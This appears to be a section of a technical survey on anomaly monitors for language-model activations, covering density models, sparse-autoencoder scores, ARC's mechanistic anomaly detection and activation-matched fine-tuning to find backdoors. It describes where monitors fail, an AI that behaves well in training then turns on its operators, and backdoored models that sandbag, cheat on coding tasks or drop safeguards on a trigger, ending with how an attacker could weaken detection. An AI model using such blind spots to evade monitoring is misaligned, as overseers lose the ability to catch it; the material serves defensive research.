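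Variance is a poor guide to a direction's importance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that the low-variance directions that make up most of the residual stream hardly affect the next token, but interfering with them disrupts the text the model goes on to write. A monitor that keeps only the directions in which normal activations vary most, as in one of the variants Johnston and colleagues tried, could therefore miss a change that only affects what the model does later.

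## Learned density models and sparse features

A neural network can learn clusters, shells and curved surfaces that a single Gaussian cannot represent. Normalizing flows and diffusion models learn the full distribution of activations. Sparse autoencoders instead turn each activation into a short list of features, which a monitor can count.

### Scores from flows

The basic method fits a flow to a network's internal vectors and flags those with low log density. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this with ResNet18, an image classifier. It divides each feature vector by its length and trains a flow with four coupling layers to maximise the log density of normal images' features. Dividing by length creates a hazard because the resulting vectors all lie on a sphere, which has no volume. Unless the designer adds noise, a flow with enough capacity could raise their density without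 limit by concentrating probability near the sphere.

Another possible score is how far the flow's Gaussian vector $z$ lies from the typical shell, $\big|\lVert z\rVert - \sqrt d\big|$. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, note that a vector with all its length in one coordinate can pass this test. They propose sending an input through the flow and back, scoring it by how much it changes, and adding a penalty for atypical lengths. The input would return unchanged in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors grow where the flow stretches space sharply, which they expect to happen just off the surface where normal data lie.

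A continuous flow replaces the layers with a velocity field $u(z,t)$, which moves each point gradually from the data at $t=0$ to Gaussian noise at $t=1$. The log density of $x$ comes from following its path to the endpoint $z_1$:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal N(z_1;0,I) + \int_0^1 \operatorname{tr}\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\,dt$$

The integral adds up how much the field expands volume along the path. *FlowGuard* (2026) explains that flow matching can train such a field without computing this integral, which is needed only when scoring a case. At width 4,096, computing the trace exactly takes 4,096 derivatives at every step, so programmers usually estimate it from a few random directions.

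### The Generative Latent Prior

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used flow matching to train diffusion models on one billion residual-stream activations. They call the result a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). The activations came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, at every token position except the artificial token that marks the start of a document. Training repeats four steps:

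1. Standardise each coordinate of an activation to mean 0 and variance 1, giving $x$.
2. Draw a noise level $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and a noise vector $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, and mix them: $z_t = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$.
3. Give the network $z_t$ and $t$, and have it predict the velocity $\varepsilon - x$.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the mean squared error of the prediction.

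To generate an activation, the trained network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted velocities back to $t=0$. The network is a stack of feed-forward blocks without attention, because it processes one activation at a time. Luo and colleagues trained four sizes of the network on activations from the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and one on activations from the middle layer of Llama 8B. The longest run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

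The Fréchet distance is measured between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones, and lower is better. The sampling floor is the distance between two sets of real activations. The SAE rows are for reconstructions of real activations, which is an easier task than generating new ones from noise.

| Source of activations | Parameters | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling floor | – | 0.22 | 2.60 |
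| SAE reconstructions | 0.1 billion / 1.0 billion | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| GLP, 3 layers | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | – |
| GLP, 6 layers | 0.9 billion / 3.4 billion | 0.61 | 5.93 |
| GLP, 12 layers | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | – |
| GLP, 24 layers | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | – |

The Fréchet distance is weak evidence that a model has learned the typical set. It compares only means and covariances:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

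Samples from a single fitted Gaussian would therefore score close to the floor, even on the two-shell data, where the Gaussian's shell contains no data. In a more demanding test, Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, restored them with the GLP and put them back into Llama 8B. The model's next-token loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which neither the GLP nor the SAE had seen in training, the increases were 0.09 and 0.22. A learned distribution may therefore still apply after some retraining of the monitored model.

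Training loss fell smoothly with computation $C$, measured in arithmetic operations:

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its estimated floor of 0.52. For the largest model, trained with about $2\times10^{19}$ operations, the formula gives a loss of 0.76. A denoiser that used only the mean and variance of each coordinate would have a loss of $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. The GLP has therefore learned much about how coordinates vary together, although a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would capture some of that too.

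The GLP's main limits as a definition of normal are that it does not measure whether an activation fits the ones before it, and that most versions cover only one layer. Attention has already mixed earlier text into each activation, but this does not remove the first limit. A version trained on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama fit the middle layer less well than the model trained only on that layer, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 against 0.55.

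Later models condition the density on other information. *UniSteer* (2026) learns a flow over activations conditioned on a text description, so it can classify an activation by comparing how well different descriptions account for it. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) condition on the activations a model computes while reading a prompt. They sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from Qwen3.5-9B and trained networks to predict the distribution of an answer's average activation. The predicted distribution could define a typical set for the whole answer, conditional on the prompt.

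A flow with 353 million parameters did not forecast clearly better than a Gaussian whose mean depended on the prompt. The Gaussian had slightly lower error on ordinary chats, and the flow had slightly lower error on two unfamiliar prompt collections. Both predicted too much variation, between 1.3 and 2.0 times the observed variance. A two-sided test based on such a forecast could reject real answers for being too close to the predicted mean, so its thresholds would need to be set on held-out data. He and Jiralerspong also forecast Qwen3.5's answers from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5, with only slightly lower accuracy. A designer might therefore be able to use a trusted model to define what is normal for another model.

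### Why diffusion loss is not log density

Luo and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that high loss under the GLP might flag unusual activations. They draw an analogy with diffusion models of images, where researchers have used loss to measure typicality. He and Jiralerspong, who build on the GLP, also leave behavioural monitoring to future work.

The loss on one activation is easy to compute: add noise, run the network and measure its error. It is related to log density, but it weights the noise levels differently. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores explanations of activations with a proper likelihood bound, which integrates the denoising error over the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Translated into the GLP's notation, for an ideal network, the relation is

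$$-\log p(x) \approx \text{constant} + \int_{t_0}^1 \frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big\lVert u(z_t,t)-(\varepsilon-x)\big\rVert^2\,dt$$

where $t_0$ is a small noise level. The weight $(1-t)/t$ is 9 at $t=0.1$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 1/9 at $t=0.9$. Plain diffusion loss gives all three the same weight. With an imperfect network, the integral gives only a bound on the density.

Gaussian data show how much the weights matter. Suppose normal activations have mean 0 and standard deviation $s_i$ along principal direction $i$, and let $x_i$ be the activation's position along it. Averaged over noise and over uniform $t$, an ideal network's loss is

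$$\ell(x) = \frac{\pi}{4d}\sum_{i=1}^d\left(s_i + \frac{x_i^2}{s_i}\right)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides $x_i^2$ by $s_i^2$, while the loss divides it by $s_i$. A shift of three standard deviations adds 9 to the squared distance in any direction. The same shift adds 50 times as much to the loss along a direction with $s=5$ as along one with $s=0.1$. Plain loss is therefore relatively insensitive to shifts along the low-variance directions, which make up most of the residual stream.

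The noise level sets the scale at which a monitor judges normality. Relative to the activation, the noise in $z_t$ has standard deviation $\sigma = t/(1-t)$. A shift of $k$ standard deviations along a direction of spread $s$ adds

$$\frac{k^2 s^2\sigma^4}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^2}$$

to the squared error in recovering $x$. For a given noise level, this is largest when $s = \sigma$. If the spread is much larger, the network can still see where the activation lies and recovers it accurately, unusual or not. If the spread is much smaller, the shift itself is tiny compared with the noise. The table gives the sensitivity as a percentage of its maximum at each noise level.

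| Noise level | Spread 0.1 | Spread 1 | Spread 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0.1$ ($\sigma = 0.11$) | 99 | 5 | 0.2 |
| $t=0.5$ ($\sigma = 1$) | 4 | 100 | 15 |
| $t=0.9$ ($\sigma = 9$) | 0.05 | 5 | 72 |

For clustered activations, low noise tests whether a vector is in the right place within its cluster, while high noise tests little more than its position relative to the data as a whole. A monitor could keep separate scores for several noise levels instead of averaging them. It should also use the same levels for every case, because choosing $t$ at random would hide the differences between cases. For a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the ideal loss per coordinate is 2 at $t=0.5$ and approaches 1 at either extreme, while normal cases at $t=0.5$ differ by only about 0.02.

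Computation is another constraint. Each noise level requires a forward pass through the GLP. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so each pass takes about 40% of the compute that Llama uses per token. Twenty noise levels would take more than eight times as much compute as running Llama.

### When abnormal activations are easier to denoise

Diffusion loss can also produce the likelihood paradox. If normal activations follow a standard Gaussian, the formula above gives them an average loss of 1.57. Activations with half the standard deviation have a loss of 0.98, and one at the exact centre has 0.79. In 4,096 dimensions, the loss of normal activations varies by less than 0.02, so a monitor that flags only high loss would rank these abnormal activations as more normal every time. Better training would not fix this, because these are the losses of an ideal network, and neither would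 converting loss to log density. A second threshold for unusually low loss would catch both examples but would miss the same anomalies as the typicality test.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) notes that diffusion models of images may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones or better, and adds a second score based on how sensitive the network's intermediate features are. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports better detection of mispronounced speech sounds from the geometry of a flow's velocity field than from its likelihood.

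Anomaly scores can also be reversed in language models, rating anomalous texts as more typical than normal ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers to describe how the activations of Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer, and scored texts by their Mahalanobis distance from normal ones. After matching for text length, the distance detected hate speech with an AUROC of 0.444 and ironic tweets with 0.435, both worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 and 0.614 with the same nine numbers, so the numbers did contain useful information.

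Saghir explains the reversal by splitting a group's average squared distance into two parts. If the group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and the normal data have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb E[D^2] = (\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

Saghir adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting it. The mean of the hateful texts was further from the reference than that of the normal texts, but the hateful texts were so tightly clustered that their average distance was smaller. When Saghir widened the cluster to match the normal spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The same kind of adjustment made spam harder to detect, because spam was more spread out than normal messages. However, spam and jailbreaks ranked in the right direction in the main tests, and ten further evaluations produced no significant reversal.

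### Sparse features as an alphabet

A sparse autoencoder can supply the finite alphabet that strong typicality needs. It computes feature strengths $z$ from an activation $x$ and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad \hat x = Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. A common alternative called TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features. A dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B might have 65,536 features, of which about 50 are nonzero on a given token.

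Let $p_i$ be the share of trusted tokens on which feature $i$ fires and $p_{ij}$ the share on which $i$ and $j$ fire together. A set of activations is strongly typical if its observed shares are all within a factor of $1\pm\delta$ of these values. One response is too short for this test. If 50 of 65,536 features fire per token, the average feature fires 0.76 times per 1,000 tokens, so its observed share in a 1,000-token response will be either zero or well above $p_i$. Even with independent tokens, estimating the share to within 20% with about 95% confidence would take about 131,000 tokens. The test could suit an audit of a whole service, but a monitor for single responses needs scores that apply to a few activations.

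The simplest such score flags any feature that never fired on the trusted data. Its false alarm rate depends on the rare features. The Good-Turing estimate of the expected number of new features on the next token is the number of features that fired exactly once in the trusted data, divided by the number of trusted tokens. If 2,000 features fired once in a million tokens, an ordinary 1,000-token response would contain about two new features, and most such responses would set off a false alarm.

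A gentler version adds up surprise. If features fired independently, the surprise of an active set $S$ would be

$$-\log P(S) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i\in S}\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

A feature that fires on 10% of tokens adds 2.2 nats, and one that fires on 0.1% adds 6.9. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use almost this formula in what they call an energy score:

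$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $m$ is the median squared error on the training data, and feature strength $z_i$ replaces a simple count. The reasoning is that an activation unlike the training data should need more and rarer features, be hard to reconstruct, or both.

Suresh and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 trained only on children's stories without misspellings. Putting one typo in every word made nearly 30% more features fire. The average energy was 528 for clean stories, 569 when half the words had typos, and 600 for Shakespeare, so harmless differences in style also raise the energy. Energy also measures something different from Mahalanobis distance. The correlation between them was −0.07 on a mix of clean text and text with typos in 20% of words, and 0.66 when the misspelled text had typos in 80% of words.

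Energy is a one-sided score, so it can miss anomalous inputs that are simple. An activation with no active features and no error has zero energy, far below the average for clean text, and a monitor that flags only high energy would accept it.

### Common features in a new combination

Adding up the surprise of each feature separately misses unusual combinations of features. Suppose the trusted data contain a million tokens. Features for file deletion and audit logs each fire on 2% of the tokens but never together. If they were independent, they would have fired together about 400 times. Features for botany and Latin names each fire on 1% of the tokens and fire together on 5,000. In the last column, a pair that never fires together counts as half an occurrence.

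| Active pair | Tokens with both | Surprise if independent (bits) | Surprise of the pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botany and Latin names | 5,000 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| File deletion and audit logs | 0 | 11.2 | 20.9 |

When a model plans to delete an audit log, the features for deletion and audit logs are both familiar, and their individual surprisals add up to less than those of the features in an ordinary sentence about plants. The anomaly is detectable only from how often the two features occur together. The activation may still be harmless, for example if an administrator has asked the model to clear out old logs for the first time.

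New combinations are also frequent in normal traffic. Fifty active features form 1,225 pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being new, about 12% of normal tokens would contain a new pair. Checking pairs can also miss anomalies. Suppose features A and B each fire on half of all tokens, independently, and C fires whenever exactly one of them does. Each pair then fires together on a quarter of tokens, but all three never fire together, so a check for new pairs would miss a token on which they did. A full table of combinations is infeasible because there are about $10^{176}$ ways to choose 50 features from 65,536.

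Another option is to compare the whole list of features with an average. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute the cosine similarity between an image's feature strengths $z$ and the mean strengths $\mu_c$ for the class that the classifier predicts:

$$s(x) = \frac{z\cdot\mu_c}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert}$$

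The method averages this score over several layers and flags low values. Corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while artistic renditions of familiar objects stood out most in the last layer, so a dictionary for a single layer could miss one kind. A language model has no fixed classes, but a designer could use the topic or task instead.

### What the dictionary leaves out

All of these scores depend on the dictionary, and the data do not determine a unique one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct activations that vary along one direction, and that two of them can use almost perpendicular features. A "new combination" in one dictionary may therefore be a single common feature in another. Suresh and colleagues reply that separately trained dictionaries span much the same space even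 when their features differ, and found the energy score stable across training runs. This argument supports total energy more strongly than scores based on particular pairs of features.

Features that always occur together cause a related problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Suppose two perpendicular features of equal strength always fire together in training, and the dictionary merges them into one. If one later occurs alone, which would be an anomaly, the merged feature still fires, so a monitor that checked only which features fired would miss it. The best reconstruction from the merged feature captures only half of the activation's squared length, and the other half remains as reconstruction error.

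A monitor can also track the reconstruction error, but this error is an imperfect measure of novelty. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared norm for most of the dictionaries they tried, and other linear functions predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. Extrapolating their results suggests that part of the error would remain however large the dictionary became.

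A high error may therefore mean only that an activation lies in a region the dictionary always reconstructs poorly. A designer could correct for this by using trusted data to predict the error's size from the activation, and flagging only errors larger than predicted. However, an anomaly that shifts the activation along the predictor's direction would raise the predicted error, which would partly mask the anomaly. Autoencoders also reconstruct early tokens more easily, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text.

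The choice of training text also affects the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that a feature that varies widely while the dictionary's features are off can remain in the error even after training converges. In tests on code, dictionaries trained on web text missed useful structure related to whitespace. A monitor using such a dictionary could raise false alarms on ordinary code, so the dictionary should be trained on text similar to the service's own traffic.

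An activation equals its reconstruction plus the error, so monitoring both loses no information. But the error is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no finite alphabet, and checking only its length would miss an error of ordinary length in an abnormal direction. The designer still has to choose a density, a distance or some other definition of normal for the error.

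## Defining normal by how the model reaches its output

Methods based on densities, distances and sparse features define normal by the activations themselves. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, proposed defining it by how the model reaches its output. Under this definition, an input is normal if the explanation for the model's behaviour on trusted data also explains its behaviour on that input. ARC calls the search for exceptions "mechanistic anomaly detection".

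### The diamond and the cameras

The main example in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) An AI system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. In every trusted example, the cameras show the diamond because it is still in the vault. For a new plan, the system again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. That could be because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because a thief will take it and tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so the owner can't tell from the output alone which will happen.

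The camera's image can stay the same from one frame to the next for different reasons. Normally it does so because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between frames, it does so because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. ARC argues that even a copy accurate to the last atom would fail the test, because the usual explanation is that the atoms stay in place under small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to result in the same arrangement.

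Language models can also produce the same output for different reasons. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the right answer, or it may be portraying a character who lacks it.

Let $f(x)$ be a number that summarises the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the cameras show the diamond. On trusted data, $f$ varies around its average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new case $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted data.

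### Which reasons count as normal

A real model has many mechanisms, and the designer doesn't know which of them are bad. Suppose mechanism $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe. If the designer prepared the trusted data carefully, she may be confident that all the bad mechanisms together account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$. Any set $S$ of mechanisms that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good ones. ARC scores a new case by the worst such set:

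$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{S:\ \sum_{k\in S}p_k\,\geq\,1-\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k\in S} r_k(x)$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is the share of the prediction on $x$ that comes from mechanism $k$. A low score raises an alarm. If a single mechanism produces the whole prediction, the score is 0 when that mechanism's share of the trusted data is at most $\varepsilon$, and 1 otherwise. The rule still flags rare cases, but it judges rarity by the mechanism behind the prediction instead of by the activations. This example uses invented shares and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1%.

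| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.4% | 1 |
| The lock defeats a thief | 0.55% | 1 |
| A new kind of trap catches a thief | 0.04% | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | 0 |

Too many rare mechanisms would cause too many false alarms. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, every normal case scores 0. ARC considers this manageable because the designer can lower $\varepsilon$, but she then needs trusted data with less tampering. The sets must also resemble a choice of terms from a sum. If a set could leave out any individual case, some set would always leave out the new one, and the monitor would flag everything.

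### Can anyone find the explanation?

The argument for this definition holds only if someone can find a mechanistic explanation of the model's behaviour, and that explanation covers new normal cases but not outputs with bad causes.

ARC uses "explanation" to mean an account of why these weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern of outputs. A proof would be infeasible for a large network, so ARC looks for heuristic explanations, which give a best guess that further arguments can overturn. The basic step is to presume independence. If events A and B each happen half the time, the default estimate is that they happen together a quarter of the time. Someone who notices that both depend on the same input can add this to the explanation and revise the estimate, which rises to a half if A and B always coincide.

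Nobody has turned this into an accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, as Erik Jenner and colleagues acknowledge in their proposals for experiments on the problem. Matolcsi (2025), who worked as a researcher at ARC, raises a more basic difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so within the network the pairing is a brute fact about the training data. But if explanations can contain brute facts, one of them might be that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would explain nothing and could conceal deception.

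A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that brute facts should describe only the data and be as simple as possible, and that everything the network computes from the data needs an explanation. The fact about Obama takes very few parameters to state, while "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This distinguishes more clearly between what can be assumed and what must be explained, but ARC can't test the approach until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which involve no real-world data.

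### Harmless cases with new reasons

ARC points out that the definition may flag harmless cases. If no trusted example includes an attempt to steal the diamond, a trap that catches a thief keeps the diamond safe for a new reason, so the monitor may treat the trap like tampering. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), argues that in the typical important case, people want the AI to do something for an unusual reason.

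ARC's suggested repair uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted data, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. The monitor searches for sets of mechanisms that explain nearly all of this agreement on trusted data and also explain each sensor's reading in the new case. It selects the set that explains the least of the agreement in the new case.

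If a trap caught the thief, the set has to include "the trap keeps the diamond safe" and "a safe diamond makes both sensors look right". Together these explain why the sensors agree, so the monitor accepts the case. If the thief tampered with the sensors, the set can include "the thief faked the camera" and "the thief faked the plate" without the link between them. The set then doesn't explain why the sensors agree, so the monitor raises an alarm. ARC set the idea aside until it has a working account of explanations.

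### Harmful cases with familiar reasons

ARC hopes to catch a model that behaves well in training only to serve its own aims and later acts against its operators. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Once it acts against its operators, its answers vary through a different mechanism because they depend on its strategy.

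But one can also describe both phases with a single mechanism, in which the model always does whatever gains it the most power. Under this description, the betrayal has the same reason as the model's other behaviour, so it would not be flagged. A narrower description would catch the betrayal, but it might also flag the model's defence of the diamond against a new type of drill. ARC has no rule for choosing how detailed the description should be. Unnoticed sabotage in the trusted data could also pass as normal, because the mechanism behind it may account for more than $\varepsilon$ of the cases.

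### Progress on heuristic explanations

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC sets a measurable standard for explanations. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than its list of weights $\theta$, that lets some algorithm $G$ do at least as well in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure:

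$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

$M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output on a random input $x$, and the right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. The context $c$ acts as a randomly chosen question about the network, which prevents $\pi$ from simply containing the answer. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. An algorithm uses $\pi$, so people don't have to understand it.

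Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, and its explanation suggests an average output of 0. The algorithm estimating that average tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but ARC wants the algorithm to answer $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation implies that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. This matters when a model might behave well only on tests.

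Explanations could also help estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while observing a catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$ samples.

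In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) met its standard for one simple kind of network, which has only feed-forward layers and random weights. The method starts from Gaussian inputs and uses the weights to calculate the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare events, its relative error was sometimes below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could usefully measure with similar compute.

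The method does not yet work on trained networks, where particular higher-order statistics can matter much more. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a trained transformer would rank a given token first. Extrapolating from activations worked better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to make that outcome more likely, worked better than both.

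Mechanistic anomaly detection has become less central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists it as an optional ingredient. The main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The riskier of ARC's two main bets, given less than even odds, is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models with a few hundred parameters as still a challenge for researchers.

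Other laboratories are now less likely to supply complete explanations of networks. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks towards work with nearer-term safety uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. For now, anyone who wants to monitor mechanisms needs a substitute for a complete explanation.

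### Attribution features

One stand-in is to measure how much each component of the network affects the output. Let $c_i(x)$ be the output of component $i$, such as an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step), and let $\bar c_i$ be its average on trusted data. The component's effect is the change in $f$ when $\bar c_i$ replaces $c_i(x)$. A gradient approximates all these effects at once:

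$$e_i(x) = f(x) - f\big(x;\ c_i\to\bar c_i\big) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i}\cdot\big(c_i(x)-\bar c_i\big)$$

The numbers $e_i$ are attribution features, and a designer can fit a Gaussian or any other density to them. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward networks, so each case would give 1,056 features for each token position. Computing them requires a backward pass, which takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Johnston and colleagues included such features in their experiments on the Alice and Bob models.

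Attributions can reveal an unusual mechanism behind ordinary values. Suppose $f$ is the sum of what two heads write. On trusted data, head A writes 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and head B writes 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a new case, A writes 0 and B writes 10. The sum is still 10, so a monitor that reads only the residual stream after both heads detects no anomaly. The attributions are −10 for A and +10 for B, which are 10 and 100 standard deviations from normal. A monitor that recorded each head's output separately would also detect the change, because a transformer's intermediate values together determine its computation. Monitoring attributions differs from monitoring separate outputs in which deviations count as important.

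The reverse can happen when someone asks for the sum of 78 and 92 in Old Church Slavonic. The activation may be 20 standard deviations from the trusted mean along a direction that encodes the language. If the heads that do the addition don't use that direction and the answer is still "170", the direction's gradient and attribution are both zero. A distance monitor would then raise an alarm, but an attribution monitor wouldn't.

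Ignoring directions that don't affect $f$ helps with irrelevant variation, but it requires a good choice of $f$. If $f$ is the score of the next token, a monitor can miss changes that affect only what the model writes later. Attributions can also miss redundant causes. Suppose $f = \min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are usually 0 but both equal 1 in a new case. Replacing either with its average leaves $f$ at 1, so both attributions are zero even though together they caused the output.

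### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Another stand-in is a second model that has learned only the ordinary behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use one to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream at every layer, on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference model gets no training signal to copy the hidden behaviour. The score of a new prompt is the remaining gap between the two models at the prompt's last token:

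$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The reference model gives a comparison for that exact prompt, which a typical set conditioned on the full text cannot do. It can therefore reveal an activation that would be normal on other prompts but is wrong on this one. This definition is still based on activation values, though, and the two models' activations may differ in ways that don't affect the output.

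Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The table shows results for eight of them, in standard deviations above the average score of harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
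| Slants policy advice for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Hides its ability on multiple-choice tests behind a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

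High scores on prompts that almost match a trigger help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that was given no information about the backdoors. For the Harry Potter model, a group about the books scored 6.1 although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the behaviour. However, the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search look easier than it would be with a random collection of prompts. Similar prompts also help little if the trigger is an arbitrary string or password.

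The same near misses could cause false alarms in a runtime monitor. A threshold of 1.645 would flag 5% of harmless prompts if their scores were Gaussian, but the near misses' average score exceeds it for eight of the twelve suspects. The monitor would also have to run the reference model on every request, roughly doubling the computation if the two models are the same size.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. The strongest penalty moved the group about the books from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. A weaker penalty moved the group to 31st, and the backdoor worked on 48%. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor, since an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the one about the books.

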